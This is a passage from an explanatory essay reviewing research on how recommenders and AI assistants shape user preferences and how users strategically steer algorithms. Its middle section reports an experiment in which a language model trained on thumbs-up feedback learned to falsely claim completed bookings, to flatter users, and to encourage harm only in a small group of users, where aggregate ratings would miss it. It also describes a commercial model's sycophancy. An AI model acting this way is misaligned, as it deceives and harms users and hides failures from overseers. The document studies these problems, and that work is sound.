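| The person right now, ignoring all later effects | Still allows some harmful influence, and makes the system less capable |
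| One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it may change the person into someone else |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the first row, and that standard RLHF resembles the second because people judge responses after seeing them.

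An assistant that judges outcomes by what the user originally wanted can still have a reason to change the user, as another of the examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. In it, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will come to hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will still make him a poet and keep him one.

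The approach based on considered interests belongs in the row with one chosen version of the person. Its advantage is that it specifies how to choose the version. However, an informed and reflective Derek might still want to write poetry, and a system that helped him do so would still leave him miserable.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't avoid the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because the first step brings a loss of 100. But it has an incentive to recommend clickbait, which attracts attention now and erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

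The rule in the last row of the table is the most cautious. It would stop the system from converting Bob, but also from introducing him to the music. In this respect it resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which often leaves options unranked. The rule also needs a baseline of what would happen without the system, and it's hard to say what someone's preferences would be if a platform they have used for years had never existed. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help each other in acceptable ways without having solved these problems.

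### Assistants trained on approval

Experiments with AI assistants show how such influence can emerge without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on conversations with users simulated by other language models. The training reinforced responses that earned a thumbs-up and discouraged those that earned a thumbs-down.

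The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In the travel conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see this and tended to give negative feedback if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, and users rewarded what they believed had happened, as with the software installation.

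In a more realistic version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It did so even when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible.

Aggregate statistics could easily miss a system that harms only a few users. Suppose 20 users in 1,000 approve only of harmful encouragement, and the other 980 approve only of sensible advice. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 98 per cent approval. Giving the 20 harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice gets 100 per cent, so the harmful system would win a comparison based on ratings. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

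Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

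The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback was unrealistic in some cases, particularly for risky decisions, where users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce, but not how often. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

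A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version was sycophantic (it flattered them and agreed too readily), and OpenAI withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main training signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

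*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the updated model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had rated it positively. If users rate flattery highly, a trial that relies on their ratings will favour the more flattering model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

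This is weaker evidence about the cause than a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI initially thought that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. But it still shows that a large company can find a harmful change attractive when it judges it by what users approve of at the time.

Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with greater "disempowerment potential" received higher approval ratings. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for patterns such as confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them, passing definitive moral judgement on people the user describes, and writing entire personal messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer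 than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Disempowerment potential also became more common over time.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term empowerment. The ratings are consistent with this but do not show that the users were mistaken. Someone who struggles to write to an estranged brother may be right to value a complete draft. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who do not, and the study measured the potential for harm without following users to see whether harm occurred. Developers still have a reason for caution, because training on these ratings would reinforce whatever the highly rated conversations have in common.

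### Feedback after the outcome

When people approve of advice because they are wrong about its consequences, one solution is to ask them to rate it after they know them. Suppose an assistant recommends the herbal remedy to 100 people like Nora. If they rate the advice immediately, each expects to gain from it, so the advice looks good. If they rate it later, after 5 of them have gained 7 and 95 have lost 3, their combined ratings are accurate.

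Real outcomes can take months to appear, so *RLHS* (2025), by Liang and co-authors, proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what would happen next before asking for their judgement. Training on this feedback gave users better outcomes than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction remained high, both in simulated tests on three tasks where an assistant advised a user and in experiments with people. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

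The method depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the simulation also showed the remedy working half the time, the evaluators would approve of bad advice with more confidence than before. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences develop over many stages.

Even real outcomes can mislead people, because they do not see what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 60 per cent of rashes clear up on their own and the remedy cures 5 per cent of the rest. If the 62 per cent of buyers who recover all credit the remedy, buyers will value it at 0.62 × 10 − 3 = +3.2 on average, but its true value is 0.02 × 10 − 3 = −2.8. The model that learned to talk people out of travelling could go undetected for the same reason. Someone who stayed at home would not discover that the booking tool had failed, and might be glad to have missed the bad weather.

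In hindsight, users also judge their past choices by the beliefs and goals they have now. Once converted, Bob would be grateful for his first conspiracy video. Delayed feedback is therefore most useful when people's expectations were wrong but their goals have not changed. Asking Omar the next morning about his visits would probably reveal his losses, because he still wants what he wanted before he opened the app.

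### Checking claims against experience

A user who can choose between platforms could learn which of them exaggerate. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a personal software agent that collects recommendations from several platforms and chooses between them for the user. Each item has a true value between 0 and 1, and a platform can describe it as better than it is. If the agent believes these descriptions, no platform can gain by being more honest while all the others claim a perfect 1. When every platform claims 1, the agent has no basis for comparison and chooses at random.

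To prevent this, the agent keeps a correction for each platform and subtracts it from the platform's claims. After the user has consumed an item, the agent updates the correction for the platform it came from:

new correction = old correction + η × (claimed value − true value − old correction)

η controls how quickly the agent learns. Suppose a platform always describes items worth 0.6 as worth 0.8. With η = 0.2, the agent's correction is 0.04 after one item and about 0.18 after ten, close to the full exaggeration of 0.2. The agent can learn these corrections even if the platforms never become honest. If every platform always claims a value of 1, each correction will still come to reflect how far that platform's items fall short of 1.

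But the agent learns about a platform only when the user consumes something from it, and this can leave the user worse off. Suppose the user's original platform offers items worth 0.5, another offers items worth 1, and 18 more offer items worth nothing. If all 20 claim their items are worth 1, Zheng and colleagues' result implies that the user will average at most 0.15 over the first ten choices, compared with 0.5 from staying with the original platform.

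They also prove a limit on how much exaggeration can cost the user on average:

average loss ≤ nΨ/T + δ/(2ν)

Here n is the number of platforms, T is the number of choices the user makes, and Ψ is the value lost in learning about one platform. δ is the range over which a platform's exaggeration varies, and ν measures how random the agent's choices are. With the settings in the paper's main experiments, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, Ψ is about 13.4. Suppose that, with accurate descriptions, choosing from all the platforms would be worth 0.1 more per item than using only the original one. With 10 platforms that exaggerate by constant amounts, the formula guarantees that the user is no worse off on average after 1,340 choices. If the exaggeration varies by 0.02 or more, the second term alone cancels the gain and there is no guarantee.

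Users can benefit much sooner than the formula guarantees. In one simulation, a clear average gain appeared after 128 choices, although the formula guaranteed a gain only after 1,465. In another, with 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users were worse off on average after 64 choices but better off by 0.048 per choice after 4,096. Even then, about a third of them would have done better with their original platform. In a third simulation, based on musical instruments sold on Amazon, the corrections reduced the harm from exaggeration, but the evidence did not show that users did better than with their original platform. That simulation measured value by how closely a product's description matched the user's interests, so its results provide little evidence about real satisfaction.

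All the guarantees assume that the agent learns an item's exact value once the user has consumed it. This assumption is plausible for a misleading thumbnail. It fails for a glossy product that still seems good during use, and for Omar if he believes he wanted all 24 videos. It also fails for Nora's remedy, because each agent learns only from its own user, and one person's rash is little evidence of how often the remedy works. Agents could pool their users' results, but they would then need to know how many rashes would have cleared up without the remedy.

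## When users change their behaviour to steer the algorithm

Platforms usually assume that a person's response to a video depends on the video alone. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) argues that this rarely holds, because people also respond to the algorithm. Someone who knows that clicks affect later recommendations may click on things they dislike and ignore things they enjoy.

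Suppose Omar sees a gossip video that is worth 2 to him. He believes that if he watches it, his next ten videos will be gossip worth 1 each, and that if he skips it, they will be science videos worth 3 each. Watching is then worth 2 + 10 = 12 and skipping is worth 30, so he skips a video he would have enjoyed. If he believed that the platform counted only likes, he would watch without pressing the like button, which is worth 2 + 30 = 32. If he thought his actions had no effect, he would watch the video and might also like it. His preferences are the same in all three cases, but an observer could see a different record in each because his beliefs about the algorithm affect what he does, even if they are false.

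### An experiment with randomly chosen songs

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether such beliefs change behaviour. They built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained after exclusions. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so only the instructions differed between groups.

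The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave a third group no new information.

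Compared with the third group, people told about likes gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes, and people told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer. These two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4 respectively. Participants who expected personalised recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song, perhaps giving up some enjoyment to help the algorithm learn more.

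Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that likes fell even though the instructions about listening time didn't mention them. People who expected recommendations also used controls that no instructions mentioned, such as pause, more often. These are good reasons to think that obedience doesn't fully explain the results. But if people were trying to improve their own recommendations, information about the algorithm should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. Those who didn't expect any may have been trying to help the study. In either case, how often people pressed "like" depended on what they thought it was for.

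In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described adapting their behaviour in this way on real platforms. This figure is rough because the question included examples, which may have prompted people to agree, and because ChatGPT classified the answers, with results that varied considerably between runs. One participant said they gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted more punk music. Another left the room with videos playing so that YouTube would not learn their tastes too precisely.

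This behaviour also complicates product tests. If a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one, users may prefer its choices. But Cen and colleagues point out that users may instead like its choices less and press the like button more often to change them.

### Skipping videos that one likes

In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users. About 60 per cent said they took steps to influence their feed, and around 30 per cent said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode. The sample was small, and the respondents were older than typical TikTok users.

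Many respondents had their own theories of how the algorithm works. When the researchers asked what they would watch to get more sport content, most chose a video about beard-cutting in one scenario and one about weight loss in another. More than half based such choices on what men and women traditionally watch. An observer who did not know their reasoning would conclude from the first choice that they were interested in beard-cutting.

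Haupt and colleagues also model a platform that shows new users a mixture of videos and then settles on one kind for each person. In their main example, a minority of users like most niche and most mainstream videos, but none of the majority's favourites. The majority like mainstream videos too, but no niche ones. The platform recommends the majority's favourites to anyone who has watched a mainstream video but no niche one.

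Suppose the minority like 90 per cent of both niche and mainstream videos. Under the paper's assumptions, a minority user who watches everything they like gains 0.6 during the trial period, but has a 19 per cent chance of ending up with the majority's videos. The right recommendations are worth 1.8 afterwards and the wrong ones are worth nothing, so watching everything they like is worth 0.6 + 0.81 × 1.8, or about 2.06. Skipping every mainstream video reduces the gain during the trial to 0.3 but removes the risk, so it is worth 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1.

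The platform would then have no record of minority users watching mainstream videos, although they like nine in ten of them. The skipping also harms others in the group, because once the platform predicts that minority users will avoid mainstream videos, it is more likely to misclassify a minority user who watches one. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would be at least as well off if the rest of their group watched what they liked.

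They also claim that in this example the minority would watch niche videos they dislike. The paper's own formulas imply that this would not benefit the minority, because skipping mainstream videos has already removed the risk. It would benefit them if the platform recommended niche videos only to people who had already watched one.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models people who rate content strategically to change what the platform recommends, and finds that nobody, including other users, ends up worse off.

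Haupt and colleagues propose that the platform promise to ignore views of mainstream videos, so that the minority can watch them freely. They also suggest relying more on explicit feedback, such as likes, because people can give it without forgoing anything they enjoy. This removes one reason to distort behaviour, but the music experiment suggests that others remain, since the participant who hated the punk song gave false explicit feedback.

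### Refusing tempting recommendations

The platform in that model wants what its users want, and the users have no self-control problems. Ali Shirali drops both assumptions in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, which builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' session model. System 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the user then stays. The platform wants to maximise the total time the user stays.

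Suppose Hana wants calm music while she works, but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Accepting calm music is worth 5 to her and accepting the singer is worth 4. She stays for 4 steps on average when she accepts calm music and for 10 when she accepts the singer. If she accepts everything, the platform does best by recommending the singer. If she accepts the singer with probability f, each such recommendation brings the platform 10f steps on average. Calm music brings it 4, so she has to accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time for the platform to do better by recommending calm music.

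Shirali treats this as a Stackelberg game. The users commit to a strategy first, and the algorithm responds as well as it can. The algorithm has a description of how each type of user behaves. At the start of a session, though, it has no information about which type is present, since even Hana may want the singer when she isn't working.

The platform's first recommendation therefore depends on other users. Suppose people like Hana, who want calm music, always refuse the singer, and everyone else accepts both. If the platform considers only the next recommendation, it gets 4 steps from each user by recommending calm music. If it recommends the singer, it gets 10 steps from everyone else and none from people like Hana. It will start with calm music only if at least 60 per cent of users want calm music. If everyone else refused calm music, that share would have to be at least 71 per cent.

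A platform that plans ahead is even harder to steer. If it recommends the singer first, it learns which users refuse and can switch them to calm music while everyone else keeps listening to the singer. If it values each later recommendation at 90 per cent of the one before, and the other users accept both kinds of music, it will start with calm music only if at least about 94 per cent of users want it.

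A single user can have very little influence on the totals. In a simulation in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), one strategic user among 99 who always clicked barely changed the overall click rate.

### The critical horizon

If enough users want calm music, Hana gets it from the start. Otherwise, she has to refuse the singer once to show what she wants. She loses 4 by refusing, but then gets 5 instead of 4 from each later recommendation. Over five recommendations, accepting the singer every time gives her 5 × 4 = 20 and refusing once gives her 4 × 5 = 20, so refusing leaves her better off only in longer sessions.

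Shirali uses discounting instead of a fixed session length. If Hana multiplies the value of each later recommendation by γ, refusing is better when 5γ is greater than 4, so γ must be above 0.8. Her effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the total weight she gives to the present and all future recommendations. It must exceed

value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

which here is 5/(5 − 4) = 5. If the singer were worth 4.8 to her, the critical horizon would be 25, because she would gain only 0.2 each time. With a shorter horizon than this, she accepts the singer every time, and the platform gets the behaviour it wants.

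A button that takes a little effort to press can shorten the critical horizon. Suppose pressing "not for me" lowers Hana's payoff by 0.1. The platform learns from the press which type of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer completely. She still has to keep her acceptance rate just below 40 per cent, or the singer would remain more profitable. Her first step is then worth about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

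Hana benefits from having a way to communicate that is separate from what she listens to. Shirali describes pressing the button as costly signalling, but the cost itself does not help her, and a lower cost would help her more. At a cost of 1.6, the benefit would disappear. Real buttons can be hard to find. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, notes that users reach "Not Interested" through the "Share" menu or by holding down on a video, and that some may not know it exists.

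### What the model takes for granted

The strongest assumptions are that users commit to a strategy and that the algorithm knows that strategy. A present-biased person may be unable to commit. Suppose Hana has β = 0.4 and δ = 0.9. Before the session, she plans to refuse the singer. When the recommendation appears, refusing immediately lowers her utility by 4, and she values the later gains at only 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6, so she accepts. Shirali rules out this lapse by assuming that a fully rational system 2 makes every decision to accept or refuse.

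Shirali argues that platforms have enough data to work out users' strategies. This is more plausible for large groups than for one person with an unusual plan. If the platform needed five refusals before it switched Hana to calm music, she would lose 20 instead of 4, and steering would leave her better off only in sessions of more than 25 recommendations. The model's algorithm also learns only from whether she accepts, but a real one might treat her long listening times as evidence that she wants the singer.

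The model also assumes that users know how much each kind of content is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed throughout a session. It is purely theoretical, and the music experiment did not test whether steering improves people's recommendations.

### Learning from attempts to steer

Hana's listening times would lead an observer to rank the singer above calm music. Her refusals would give the correct ranking, but they wouldn't mean she dislikes the singer, whom she enjoys. If the model is right and she has to refuse the singer to get calm music, a refusal shows only that γ times the value of calm music is greater than the value of the singer. With γ = 0.9, calm music must be worth at least 11 per cent more to her than the singer.

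If she accepts the singer, the observer learns less, because someone with Hana's tastes and γ = 0.75 would accept every time, and so would someone who preferred the singer. Their records would be identical, although only the second person would be getting what they want.

Actions that affect only later recommendations can be better evidence of considered interests, because they resemble the choice that Petra makes a day ahead. If she watches a video to the end and then asks for fewer like it, she may have watched on impulse but made the request after reflection. This gives some support for using "see less often" as a statistical anchor. But she might have enjoyed the video and just not want ten more, like the survey participants who avoided liking songs they enjoyed. And if she never presses the button, that may be because she doesn't know it is there.

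The observer also has to know what people believe about the algorithm. If Hana thinks only likes count, she will accept the singer and withhold her likes. An observer who assumes she is steering through refusals would conclude that she prefers the singer. A platform could ask users what they believe, or tell them which actions count and keep to it. After such an announcement, it would have to be careful when comparing new records with old ones, because the same click might have meant something different before.

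A platform could instead promise that nothing people do in certain sessions will affect their recommendations. Users who believed this would have no reason to steer, and Omar would watch the gossip video he had been skipping. But Hana would also lose her reason to refuse the singer, so her choices in those sessions would show what she enjoys at the time rather than what she wants her feed to contain.
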